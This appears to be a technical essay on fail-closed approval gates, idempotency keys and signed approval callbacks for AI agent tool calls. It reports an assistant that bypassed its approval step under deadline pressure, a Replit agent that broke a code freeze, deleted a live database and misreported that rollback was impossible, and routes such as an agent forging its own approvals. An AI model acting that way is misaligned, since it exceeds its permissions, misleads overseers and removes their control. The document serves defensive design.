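# Fail-closed approval and exactly-once execution of AI agent actions

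## Approvals, failure defaults and repeated actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and other software performs it. The model specifies an action by writing a tool call, which contains the name of a function, such as one that sends an email or pays an invoice, and the values to fill in. Ordinary code, called the tool-execution boundary, sits between the model's output and the service that acts on it, and can refuse the call. Developers can make this code hold a consequential call until a person approves it or a written policy permits it.

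When an action pauses for approval, the answer may arrive late, come from the wrong sender, make no sense or never arrive. A boundary that refuses the action in all of these cases fails closed. A second problem can arise after the action has been approved and sent. If the confirmation from the receiving service is lost, the boundary must either send the action again or give up. Engineers handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the action so that the receiving service applies it once and answers any repeat with the first result. Both problems are older than AI agents, and computer scientists had analysed them by 1984.

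### A transfer of $500

Suppose a company's agent asks to transfer $500 to pay a supplier's invoice, a manager approves, and the bank moves the money. The transfer passes through six steps: proposal, approval request, response, verification, execution and receipt.

The proposal is the model's tool call. The amount or the payee may be wrong because the model misread the invoice or because someone planted instructions in it. The call may also bypass the boundary. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant whose only job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked it, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and tried the permission endpoint directly. A boundary protects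 the $500 only if the agent has no other route to the bank, which in practice means that only the boundary holds the bank credentials.

Next, the boundary holds the call and sends the manager an approval request describing it. A description such as "Pay the supplier" would omit the amount and the account. The design in the lecture slides from UT Austin's *Authorization you build* shows the approver the exact targets, values, timing and preconditions. It binds the approval to these details with a hash, a short fingerprint of the content that changes when any detail changes. If the amount changes from $500 to $5,000 after the manager has reviewed the request, the fingerprints differ and the approval no longer applies.

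Managers go on holiday and read messages late, so a response to an approval request may arrive late or not at all. Someone, possibly the agent itself, may also forge the response. Vuppala points out in Biometric Update that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier requests, he wants proof of approval that the agent cannot produce itself, such as a tap on a passkey.

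Verification checks who sent the answer, whether it met the deadline, and whether it matches a request that is still open. It should also check whether circumstances have changed, because a colleague may have paid the same invoice by hand in the meantime. UT Austin's design expires approvals after fifteen minutes and rechecks the preconditions just before execution. If any have changed, the boundary stops and prepares a new request. The checking code can also crash.

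In the next step, execution, the boundary sends the transfer to the bank. The bank may refuse it, or may debit the account and send a reply that never arrives.

The receipt records the bank's transaction number and what actually changed. The agent's own account cannot replace it. The UT Austin slides give the example of a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. Despite repeated instructions to freeze all code, an agent ran a destructive command against a live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

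### Failing open and failing closed

A boundary fails closed if it refuses an action whenever a check cannot finish or does not return a valid approval. It fails open if it lets the action run whenever a check cannot finish. For example, if the server that verifies approvals goes down before a supplier is paid, a fail-open boundary makes the payment and a fail-closed one withholds it.

Neither failing closed nor failing open is safe everywhere. A bank vault stays locked in a power cut because its owners fear theft, but a door on an escape route should unlock. The UK government's *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), the fire-safety guidance for England, says that electrically powered locks on such doors should return to the unlocked position when the alarm operates, the power fails or the system has an error. National Research Council Canada's *Sentence 3.3.1.13.(10)* similarly explains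 that one of the Canadian building code's rules on electric locks is meant to keep people from being trapped inside and evacuation from being delayed.

The US standards institute NIST has a term for each design. NIST's *fail secure* describes a system that stays secure when it fails, though the failure may still damage something. Its *fail safe* describes a system that prevents damage to specified data, property and life when it fails, though the failure may still compromise security. Some doors need both properties, such as the shop emergency exit in Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency.

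Refusal is the safer default for the $500 payment, because a wrong refusal delays the payment, while money paid wrongly may never be recovered. An agent's request to shut down an overheating machine is closer to the fire door case, since the damage grows while the call waits. For emergencies, UT Austin provides a "break-glass" path that requires stronger proof of identity, logging and a later review, and it insists that an unavailable operator never counts as permission. This path helps only if an authorised person can be reached. If nobody will be available, the designers should decide in advance that this particular action needs no approval. Such a rule deliberately permits one action, whereas a boundary that fails open permits every action it guards whenever it happens to fail.

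MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes fail-open designs to the wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. At the least, such designs give administrators a false sense of security. The approval screen works in every demonstration, but actions go through without approval when the checker breaks, so an attacker who can crash the checker can get the $500 without forging an approval. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* links 129 reported vulnerabilities to this weakness. One is a June 2026 advisory, since withdrawn as a duplicate, on the OpenClaw agent, whose handlers for a chat service could fail open when a message lacked its channel type.

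The remedy takes little code. Under a US defence requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2023), a failure must follow the same execution path as a refusal. A function that checks authorisation should therefore return "false" when it hits an exception, as it would for an unauthorised user.

### Permission rather than exclusion

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic argument for this default. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system denies access unless it identifies conditions that allow it. "Fail-safe" here means refusing access, which is closer to what NIST now calls "fail secure". The paper argues that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. When a mechanism that grants permission has an error, it tends to refuse someone who should have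 access, and that person complains. An error in a mechanism that looks for reasons to exclude people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

A programmer could implement the $500 boundary in two ways. The first version stops if the answer is "deny" and otherwise pays. It works correctly when the manager answers "approve" or "deny", but it also pays when the answer is empty because the wait timed out, or when the answer reads "denied" instead of "deny". The second version pays only if the request is open, the deadline has not passed, the signature verifies, the hash matches and the answer is "approve". It therefore refuses payment in any case the programmer did not anticipate.

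Saltzer and Schroeder add the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks the authority for every access to every object. The principle also applies during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also distrust designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. For an agent, this means that approval of Monday's transfer does not cover Tuesday's, and that a boundary that restarts after a crash has to check again before it makes a payment.

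With these principles the responses sort themselves into six kinds, and only a valid approval permits execution.

| Response | In the $500 example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | A signed "approve" for this exact transfer arrives, and the boundary uses it, before the deadline | Execute |
| Denial | A signed "deny" arrives | Refuse |
| No answer | The deadline passes in silence | Refuse |
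| Expired | The "approve" arrives, or the boundary comes to use it, after the deadline | Refuse |
| Unsigned | The "approve" carries no signature, or one that does not verify, so its sender is uncertain | Refuse |
| Unknown | The answer matches no open request, or reads "probably fine" | Refuse |

Unlike the other refusals, a denial means that a person has made a decision. It helps to tell the agent this, because it may reasonably ask again after an expired answer but should not after a "no". In UT Austin's design, the boundary returns a reason, a snapshot of what it observed and a proposed next request, instead of a bare error. A replayed response, meaning a genuine approval that someone presents a second time, counts as unknown once the boundary has closed the request it belonged to. In the slides, the boundary enforces this with a nonce, a random number that it accepts only once.

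### The lost acknowledgement

Suppose the manager's approval is valid and the boundary sends the transfer, but thirty seconds pass without a reply. The caller can't tell why, or whether the money has moved. The request may have disappeared before reaching the bank, or the bank may have moved the money and the reply disappeared. The bank's computer may also have crashed before or after the debit, or it may just be slow.

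*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system built at Xerox that let a program on one machine run a procedure on another as if it were local. If the call returned, the system guaranteed that the procedure had run "precisely once". If the caller got an exception instead, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The user also could not tell whether the server had crashed or the network had failed. A call had no time limit as long as the other machine acknowledged the caller's periodic probes. The probes distinguished a slow server from a dead one, but after a real breakdown the caller still could not tell whether the procedure had run.

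Sending more messages cannot remove the uncertainty about whether a message arrived. The Main Thread's *Message queues delivery guarantees demystified* explains this through the Two Generals problem, in which two parties try to become certain of an agreement over a channel that can lose messages. If a fixed exchange always made both certain, it would have to do so even when its last message was lost, because the sender would never find out about the loss. The parties could therefore leave that message out. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until none remain.

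What the caller can choose is a policy for silence. Under at-most-once delivery it sends the request and never repeats it. Under at-least-once delivery it repeats the request until an acknowledgement comes. The number of $500 transfers that result depends on which message went missing:

| Policy | The request went missing | The reply went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never resend | 0 | 1 |
| Resend until a reply arrives | 1 | 2 or more |
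| Resend, and the bank recognises repeats | 1 | 1 |

The caller gets no reply in either column, so it cannot choose "resend" for one and "never resend" for the other. A network alone therefore cannot guarantee exactly-once delivery. The bottom row gets the right number by changing the receiver, assuming that the connection eventually recovers and the bank still has a record of the earlier request. Alivedise's *Idempotency and Exactly-Once Semantics* describes exactly-once processing as at-least-once delivery combined with idempotent consumers. Duplicates still travel over the network, but only one of them has an effect. Current products leave it to their customers to make the consumers idempotent. Copes's *Design for at-least-once delivery* says that Cloudflare Queues, a commercial message service, will deliver some messages twice and that the occasional duplicate is part of the contract.

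### Idempotence

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the balance to 100" is idempotent because the balance is 100 after the first run and still 100 after the second. "Add 100" is not, because a second run adds another 100. In symbols, f is idempotent when f(f(x)) = f(x).

Rewriting actions in the "set" form does not work well for money. If a customer deposits $50 between two copies of "set the balance to 100", the second copy erases the deposit. A bank transfer subtracts from one account and adds to another. The idempotency key avoids the problem by changing the instruction to "make transfer number 7041, unless you have already made it", which is harmless to repeat as long as the bank records the number together with the debit.

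Birrell and Nelson used an identifier similar to the key. Each call carried one, consisting of the calling machine, the process and a rising sequence number. The server kept the last number from each caller and discarded any packet whose number was not higher. This caught duplicates sent by the communication software, but if a program received an exception and called again, the new call would get a fresh number and the server would run the procedure again. *End to end arguments in system design* (Chidera, 2022) draws the general lesson from a classic paper of the same name. Duplicates that come from an application's own retries look like different messages to the network, so only the application can suppress them. In the $500 case, whatever decides to retry must send the old key.

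The response to a repeated request also matters. Vercel's *What is idempotency* notes that the HTTP standard defines idempotency by the state of the server, so a second request to delete a file may return "not found" and still be idempotent. However, a model may read "not found" as a failure and try something else. Vuppala's design in Biometric Update avoids this by returning the original tracking number to an identical retry. He also proposes testing the design by cutting the connection after the system has saved the request but before the tracking number gets back, then retrying and verifying that exactly one request exists.

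Brooker (2014) knew of no nice solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists. Some receiving services cannot recognise a repeated request. With such a service, the boundary can look up whether the action happened, though "no such transfer" may only mean that the request is still on its way. If it cannot look this up, it has to stop and leave the question to a person.

### One approval, two payments

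Rejecting invalid approvals does not prevent a valid one from being used twice. Suppose the manager approves a $500 transfer at 10:00. The boundary checks everything and sends the transfer, and the bank debits $500, but the reply is lost. At 10:01 the boundary tries again. The signature still verifies, the fifteen-minute limit has not passed, and the hash still matches because the transfer has not changed. All the checks correctly pass, so the bank debits another $500 and the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

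With a single-use approval, the boundary still has to choose between at-most-once and at-least-once execution. If it marks the approval as used before it sends the transfer, a lost request leaves the supplier unpaid and the boundary treats any retry as a replay. If it marks the approval afterwards, a crash in between leaves the approval open for a second payment. The boundary can avoid both failures if the approval authorises one identified transfer, however many times the boundary has to send it. The boundary fixes the idempotency key when it asks the manager, includes it in what the manager approves, and repeats it on every attempt.

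The approval check is also necessary, because the key only prevents a payment from being repeated. Without the check, someone with a forged approval and a valid key could still get the bank to pay them once.

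## A policy engine that denies on every error: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

On 2 April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of seven open-source packages that developers can add to agents they have already built. One of them, Agent OS, contains a policy engine, a program that compares a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the engine intercepts every action before execution and makes 99% of its decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds. It attaches at points where agent frameworks already let outside code run. Microsoft put the check in the execution path because, in its experience, developers tend not to adopt optional security.

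The toolkit's newer policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, defines eight points at which the engine can check an agent's run. The point just before a tool call corresponds to the tool-execution boundary. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. The model proposes an email, and the host (the program that runs the agent) passes the tool's name and arguments to the engine. The engine finds an outside address and returns "deny".

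The host then has to withhold the email, because the engine cannot stop it. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes the engine responsible for deciding and the host responsible for enforcement. A denial is therefore useful only if the host consults the engine before every call and enforces the decision.

### Decision record 0013

The toolkit's developers explain their main design choices in architecture decision records, short documents that set out the context of a choice, the decision and its consequences. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), dated 10 April, deals with errors inside the policy engine. It names three kinds and then adds any other exception that the code does not handle. In the email example, they might look like this:

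- **Malformed context:** the host leaves out the recipient's address, so the engine has nothing to compare with the rule.
- **Backend timeout:** the engine passes the question to a separate policy server, which does not reply in time.
- **Failed pattern compilation:** an administrator describes the permitted addresses with a search pattern but forgets a closing bracket, so the software cannot read the pattern.
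- **Any other unhandled exception:** a bug crashes the matching code.

In each case the engine immediately returns "deny" and gives a policy evaluation error as the reason. It also writes an audit entry marked `error: true` and logs the full error trace with a snapshot of the context, so an administrator can tell a broken rule from one that worked and refused the email. The engine does this whether it uses a single set of rules, rules attached to folders or an external policy server.

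The engine has no configuration flag that makes it fail open, but the code around it may have one. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an adapter for the Strands agent framework whose error setting can be "throw", "proceed" or "deny". The default, "throw", presumably passes the error to the calling program. If "proceed" does what its name suggests, an operator could let calls run after an error without changing the engine.

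Microsoft gives two reasons for denying on every error. The first is that if errors let actions through, anyone who can cause an error can get around every rule. The second, which matches Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about complaints, is that a badly written pattern soon gets fixed if it blocks legitimate emails but may go undetected if it lets every email through.

I find the security reason the stronger of the two.

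The second depends on the error being silent, but a fail-open engine could raise an alarm whenever it skipped a check. The alarm would still come too late for an email already sent or a payment nobody can recover. The argument about complaints also assumes somebody is watching. An agent working overnight may be refused for hours before anyone notices, and it may request the same action again.

Record 0013 covers errors in the engine, but a manager's silence is not an error, so the boundary needs a time limit to detect it. The toolkit supports human approval, and a code sample from Microsoft requires two approvals and sets a thirty-minute limit.

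### How an exception handler opens the gate

A programmer can write the engine's check in two ways that look almost the same. This version fails open:

```
blocked = false
try:
    blocked = (policy.evaluate(call) == "deny")
catch any error:
    log(error)

if blocked: refuse(call)
else:       run(call)
```

This one fails closed:

```
allowed = false
try:
    allowed = (policy.evaluate(call) == "allow")
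catch any error:
    log(error)

if allowed: run(call)
else:       refuse(call)
```

Both versions contain the same catch-all handler, which logs any error and lets the program continue. If the policy server times out in the first version, `blocked` keeps its starting value of false, so the call runs. In the second version, `allowed` stays false, so the program refuses the call.

The handler makes the first version dangerous. Without it, the timeout would normally halt the program before it reached `run(call)`, and the email would stay unsent. A programmer who adds the handler to stop the agent from crashing also removes this accidental protection. The log entry helps only if somebody reads it.

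In both versions, `run(call)` sits outside the `try` block. An error while sending the email is a different problem from an error in the policy check, since the email may already have gone out.

Some products use both defaults. Arcjet, which sells security software for agents, explains in *needsApproval and LangGraph interrupt() are not a security policy* that a direct call to its `guard()` function fails open. Its wrappers, which run the check before the tool they enclose, deny by default when the check cannot finish. A developer who calls `guard()` directly can use `hasFailedOpen()` to find out whether the check was skipped and, if so, refuse the action.

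This split can make sense because developers can use the direct call to screen incoming text before the agent has proposed anything, and a wrapper can still stop a harmful tool call later. But a developer using Arcjet might make the direct call the only check before a payment and forget to test whether it failed open. Microsoft's engine returns a denial when it hits an error, without any further code.

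### What the Open Agent Passport results measure

The Open Agent Passport is another open specification for checking tool calls before they run. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes and tests the design. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. Before each tool call, the engine checks that the passport is active and lists the action, then finds and applies the rules for that action. It refuses the call if the passport is invalid or the rules are missing. Operators may switch it to fail open during development or migration, and the audit log records the change. Uchibeke founded the company that develops and operates the software he tested.

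The engine took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, and 99% of decisions took at most 77 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time requests take to reach the server. Running the engine locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it required starting a separate Python process. Uchibeke considers the delay acceptable because tools typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds to run.

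The security results come from a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The two levels that he compares used the same model and the same engine but different rules:

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Any merchant, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
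| Decisions by the engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, 202 attempts never reached the engine because the model did not request a transfer. The engine allowed 581 of the 586 calls that did reach it. The other seven successes happened before the company had fully connected the engine.

The difference between 74.6% and zero comes almost entirely from the rules. Both levels failed closed, so the comparison does not test the effect of failing closed. A passport that lists no permitted actions makes the engine refuse every transfer, however persuasive the participant was. A bank could not use this policy because it would also refuse honest customers' transfers. A more informative test would use a policy that permits some transfers, then count the bad ones it allows and the good ones it blocks.

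Failing closed accounted for 150 of the 1,911 denials under the restrictive policy, or about 8%. These were evaluation errors, where a call lacked a required field or contained the wrong type of value. A fail-open engine would have let those calls through to the banking tool, but some or all might have failed there anyway, so failing closed prevented between zero and 150 transfers.

These errors matter because the engine allows any call that no rule refuses. A typical rule refuses a payment if the amount exceeds the limit. In some programming languages, comparing a missing amount with a limit gives "false", so the rule would not apply and the payment would pass. The specification prevents this by listing the fields each action requires, and the engine denies any call that lacks one.

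The contest did not measure the value of failing closed. That would require keeping the rules fixed, making the engine fail on a known share of calls, and comparing failing closed with failing open. The contest also did not test human approval, because the software does not yet implement the decision that would refer a call to a person. Uchibeke adds that participants chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

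### The case against failing closed

The most obvious drawback of failing closed is that an outage stops legitimate work. A policy server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during that time a fail-closed boundary blocks every agent that depends on the server. *ADR 0013* accepts that faulty rules will also block legitimate actions until somebody corrects them.

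One reply is to make outages rarer. Microsoft designed its engine to be stateless, so it keeps no information between decisions, and a company can run many copies and lose one without losing the service. This helps less if all the copies consult the same external policy server. *0005 fail closed defaults*, a decision record from another open-source project, accepts the loss of availability for high-risk actions and concludes that timeouts and retries deserve more work than in an ordinary service. It also proposes a reduced service for read-only and low-risk actions during an outage.

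A reduced service of this kind is compatible with failing closed if the designers decide in advance which actions it covers. But an action's risk can depend on what the agent did before. Microsoft notes that permission to post in a chat channel is harmless when the agent is posting a meeting summary but dangerous once it has read a confidential document. A list of low-risk tools must therefore account for the information the agent already has.

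A second objection is that anyone who can cause errors in a fail-closed engine can block the agent. According to Microsoft's record, the same person could bypass a fail-open engine. For payments, risking an interruption is usually better than risking a theft. Designers can limit the interruption by ensuring that an error in one request denies only that request, and by restricting how much of the engine's capacity any one user can occupy.

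Operators may also disable a gate that refuses too often. Microsoft's engine has no fail-open flag, but an operator under pressure can still remove the engine or write a rule that allows everything. The Open Agent Passport's override is at least logged, though an operator may forget to turn it off after a migration. A gate can also be disabled by accident, as happened when a setting was misspelt in an extension for TYPO3, a website management system.

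The best protection against this is to reduce wrongful refusals. Administrators can test a new pattern before they deploy it, which would catch the missing bracket before it blocked any email. They can also ask for human approval less often. Arcjet recommends reserving it for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as a charge or an email to a customer, because reviewers who see too many routine requests start to approve them without checking.

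### Refusing the second half of a change

The hardest case for failing closed is a change that needs several tool calls, because stopping halfway can be less safe than finishing. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that an online shop uses to reach its database. It first sets the new password on the database, then gives it to the shop. The boundary allows the first call, but the policy server fails before the second. The boundary then fails closed and refuses the second call, so the shop still has the old password, cannot reach its database and stops taking orders.

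The policy engine does not solve this by itself. According to Microsoft, it evaluates each call separately and can take earlier calls into account only if the host includes them in the information it sends. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* confirms that the toolkit does not connect sequences of individually allowed actions. Even if the host reported the first call, that would not help here, because the server that needs the report is down.

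Often the agent's developers can avoid the problem by rearranging the steps so that the shop works after each one:

| Step | Result if the boundary refuses it |
|---|---|
| Add a second login to the database | The shop keeps using the old login |
| Switch the shop to the second login | The shop keeps using the old login, and the second stays unused |
| Delete the old login | The shop uses the second login, but the old password still works |

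A refusal now never takes the shop offline. It can still leave a security problem, because a stolen old password would work until the last step succeeds.

If the calls cannot be rearranged, the boundary can get a decision on both before it runs the first. If the rules forbid the second call, the boundary runs neither. If they allow both, it stores a permission for the second call, which it can use even if the policy server fails in between. The drawback is that the boundary then relies on an earlier decision, which Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted because authority can change. The stored permission should therefore expire soon and cover only that exact call.

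Another option is to undo the first step. The toolkit includes software for coordinating sagas, which are sequences of steps with matching undo actions. In the example, the undo action restores the old password. But restoring a password is also a tool call, so an outage that blocks the second step would block the undo too. The boundary needs to authorise the undo action before the change begins and keep that permission where it can use it without the policy server.

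Some actions can't be undone. If the agent also has to email customers that the maintenance is complete, it should send that email after every other step that an error could block.

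## Signed approval callbacks: Slack buttons and approver-held keys

A policy engine inside the company can answer within a millisecond, but a manager's answer has to come back from a phone or laptop elsewhere. One way to collect that answer is through Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the $500 example, the boundary posts a Slack message describing the transfer, with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. When the manager presses one, Slack's servers send a web request, called a callback, to an address the company has registered.

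Slack's servers are outside the company's network, so this address has to be open to the public internet, and anybody who learns it can send requests to it. The sender writes the body of a web request, so a forger can include the same manager's name, request number and word "approve" that Slack would. HTTPS, the encryption that websites use, does not expose the forgery, because it usually proves the server's identity but not the caller's. An unsigned callback therefore shows only that the sender knew the address, and the sender could be the agent itself if it can make web requests.

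### How Slack signs a request

Slack's older defence was a fixed token in every request. Anyone who saw one request could copy the token into a forged one. Slack now strongly recommends a signature computed from the request's content with a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC).

An HMAC is a short code that a person or program can compute from a message only with a secret key. Slack gives the company a signing secret and keeps a copy. It computes the code for each callback and sends the two together. The boundary computes the code again from the message it received. If the codes match, somebody with the secret produced the message, and nobody has changed it since. The formula is:

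HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function (SHA-256 in Slack's case), K is the secret padded with zeros to 64 bytes, and m is the message. The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns.

The second hash fixes a flaw in the simpler recipe H(K ‖ m) by hiding SHA-256's internal state. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, and its output is its internal state after the last block. With the simpler recipe, anyone who sees the code for one message can continue from that state and compute a valid code for a longer message that begins the same way.

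To verify a callback, the boundary takes these steps:

1. It reads the body exactly as it arrived, and the time of sending from the `X-Slack-Request-Timestamp` header.
2. It refuses the callback if that time is more than five minutes from its own clock.
3. It joins the version number, the timestamp and the body with colons, which gives a string such as `v0:1531420618:token=xyzz...`.
4. It computes the HMAC of this string and puts `v0=` in front.
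5. It compares the result with the `X-Slack-Signature` header.

The boundary has to hash the body before any other software parses it. The body in Slack's example contains `command=%2Fwebhook-collect`, where `%2F` stands for a slash. A web framework that parses the body and rewrites it may produce a plain slash, which means the same but changes the hash. The boundary would then refuse genuine approvals. Refusing them is safe, but a developer who cannot find the cause may be tempted to turn verification off. Hashing first also keeps text from unknown senders away from the parser.

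The last step, comparing the codes, also needs care because an ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right. A forger who could measure the difference could work out the 64-character code one character at a time, in at most 1,024 guesses (16 per character) instead of 16⁶⁴. Network delays vary, so the forger would have to repeat each guess many times, and each timestamp is valid for at most ten minutes. A constant-time comparison prevents the attack by checking every character, even after finding a mismatch. Slack recommends a comparison function made for HMACs, and its Python library uses `hmac.compare_digest`.

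### Either side of the five-minute window

The timestamp in Slack's example, 1531420618, counts seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 18:36:58 UTC on 12 July 2018. Whether the boundary goes on to check the signature depends on its own clock:

| Boundary's clock | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18:31:57 | 301 seconds behind | Refuse |
| 18:31:58 | 300 seconds behind | Check the signature |
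| 18:41:58 | 300 seconds ahead | Check the signature |
| 18:41:59 | 301 seconds ahead | Refuse |

A forger who holds an old callback cannot give it a new timestamp, because the timestamp is part of the signed string. But the check depends on the boundary's clock. If the clock is four minutes behind, a callback stays acceptable for nine minutes after Slack sends it. If the clock is more than five minutes ahead, the boundary rejects every genuine callback.

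The window limits the age of Slack's callback, which Slack sends when the manager presses the button. A manager who presses "Approve" three days late still produces a fresh callback with a valid signature. The boundary therefore needs a separate deadline for each approval request, and must refuse even a correctly signed callback if it arrives after that deadline or matches no open request.

### How verification comes to fail open

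A few words of code can disable all of this:

```
if secret and signature_header and not test_mode:
    if not signature_is_valid():
        refuse()
        stop

handle_approval()
```

The first line decides whether to verify at all, and each of its conditions is a design defect.

If somebody sets up a new server and forgets to configure the secret, it is empty and this code accepts every callback. Verifying callbacks with an empty secret would be no better, because anyone can compute an HMAC with an empty key. The program should refuse to start without a secret, as the example program in Silva's *slackverifier*, a third-party Go package, does.

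The condition on `signature_header` skips the check when the signature is missing, so a forger only has to leave it out. The fix is to treat a missing signature as a failed check. Slack's Python library returns "false" when the headers are missing, and the sample code in Hookdeck's *Slack Webhooks* also returns "false" when the secret is missing. The Haskell library *Web Slack Experimental RequestVerification* has separate errors for a missing signature, an unknown signature version and a timestamp outside the window. These let an operator tell a faulty clock from a possible forgery, while the boundary refuses the request in every case.

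Developers add a test mode that skips signature verification because they cannot easily get Slack to sign messages for a program on their own laptop. If that mode is enabled on the live server, verification is off for everyone. The code should have no such mode. Tests can instead sign their own messages with a test secret and send them through the real check. Slack's Python library accepts a substitute clock, so a test can set the time to 12 July 2018 and verify a stored message from that day.

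Slack also offers mutual TLS, in which its servers present a certificate when they open the connection. The receiving company's outer server reads the domain name from the certificate and passes it to the application in an extra header. If a caller writes that header and the outer server forwards it, the application may mistake the caller for Slack. Slack tells developers to make sure the header was not already in the request and to accept only the exact domain they expect.

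### What a valid Slack signature leaves open

Somebody could copy the manager's approval from a log file and resend it three minutes later. The signature would verify because the bytes are the same, and the timestamp would still be inside the window. A shorter window would not solve this, since a program can resend a message within a second.

The boundary can stop the replay with a single-use identifier, like the nonce in UT Austin's design. It creates the identifier with the approval request and attaches it to the buttons, so that it comes back inside the signed body. When an answer arrives, the boundary has to check that the request is open and close it in a single operation, or two copies that arrive together may both find it open. In a database, that operation might be:

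```
UPDATE approvals SET state = 'approved'
WHERE id = 7041 AND state = 'pending'
```

The database applies competing updates to the same row one at a time. Only one of them changes the row, and the boundary ignores the callback whose update changed nothing. If the boundary crashes after the update, the stored approval survives, and the idempotency key makes it safe to send the payment again.

The HMAC shows that a holder of the secret sent the callback, but it doesn't prove who pressed the button. The boundary relies on Slack to identify the user named in the signed body, and it must still check that this user may approve payments. Slack identifies the user by their login, so a colleague at an unlocked laptop would produce the same callback, as would an agent that controls the manager's browser.

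The company itself can also access the secret. Slack suggests storing it in an environment variable, a setting that programs on a server can read. If the agent can run commands in the same environment as the boundary, it can read the secret and sign approvals in anyone's name. The boundary therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't access, and even then the company's administrators could forge an approval.

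### A key that only the approver holds

Anyone who can check an HMAC signature can also make one. With public-key signatures, the signer uses a private key to make signatures, and everyone else uses a matching public key that can only check them. If only the manager holds the private key, the boundary can verify an approval but cannot forge one.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) builds on this idea to define an approval procedure for agents, called the EMILIA Protocol (EP). The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 12, dated 16 August 2026, expires in February 2027. Its front page is marked "Standards Track", which reflects the author's aim. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission, and it is not a standard.

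Schrock's example is a wire transfer of $2.4 million that needs two approvers. It goes through four steps:

1. Software writes the action down as a structured record with the amount, the target, a hash of the recipient's account and the name of the agent that proposed it. It then hashes the record.
2. For each approver, the software prepares a second record. This contains the action's hash, a hash of the current policy, the service that is to receive the approval, a random number and a deadline fifteen minutes away.
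3. The approver's device displays the action, asks for a fingerprint or PIN, and signs the hash of the second record. The private key stays on the device.
4. The service that will make the transfer recomputes the hashes, verifies the signatures and compares the policy with the one now in force. It marks the authorization as used before it acts.

Slack's method can hash raw bytes because both sides handle the same message. In EP, several programs rebuild the record independently and must produce identical bytes. Schrock therefore prescribes a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no optional spaces. Programs must also reject a record that contains the same field twice. Otherwise, if a record had two amounts, the approver's screen might show the first while the bank pays the second.

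The initiator, usually the agent, may never approve its own action, and when a policy requires several approvers, they must all be different. Schrock also guards against combining approvals from separate attempts. Suppose one manager approves the transfer on Monday, the attempt lapses, and another manager approves a new attempt on Tuesday. These could look like two approvals for the same action, so the receiving service issues a random identifier for each attempt, which every approver signs. The service refuses the Monday and Tuesday approvals as a pair because their identifiers differ.

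An authorization can be used only once among services that share the same record of used authorizations, but two banks with separate databases could each accept it. Denials are also signed, and a denied request cannot be reopened, so an approver who changes their mind has to sign a new authorization.

In Schrock's terms, verification can return "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". The result is indeterminate when the verifier cannot get something it needs, such as the current list of revoked keys. A boundary that fails closed withholds the transfer unless the result is "satisfied". It can retry an indeterminate check, which may succeed a minute later, but there is no point in rechecking a forged signature.

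Schrock treats the approval as evidence and leaves the decision to the service's current policy, so even a "satisfied" result does not oblige the service to act. The strongest arrangement is for the bank itself to verify the approval. If a boundary between the agent and the bank verifies it instead, whoever controls the boundary's code can still bypass the check.

### What the formal models check

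Schrock's company maintains formal models of EP in TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin. A formal model describes the permitted steps of a protocol, and software searches for a sequence of those steps that breaks a stated rule. The company uses the TLA+ and Alloy models to check that nobody can replay an authorization, approve their own action, skip the procedure or complete it with too few approvals.

The Tamarin model adds an attacker who can interfere with messages, and it covers the path from a signed request to execution. Ten properties hold. The company also removed two safeguards to test whether the tool would detect the resulting flaws. When the record of used authorizations was removed, the tool found a replay of the same receipt. When the check on the exact version of the authority registry was removed, it found an attack that used an outdated version.

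The Tamarin model assumes that signatures are unbreakable and does not cover the inner workings of the fingerprint prompt, errors in reading the record, wrong clocks or approvers who conspire. Its standalone version covers only the case where both of two approvers must approve. None of the models shows that the bank executes a payment only once after receiving it, so EP still needs an idempotency key.

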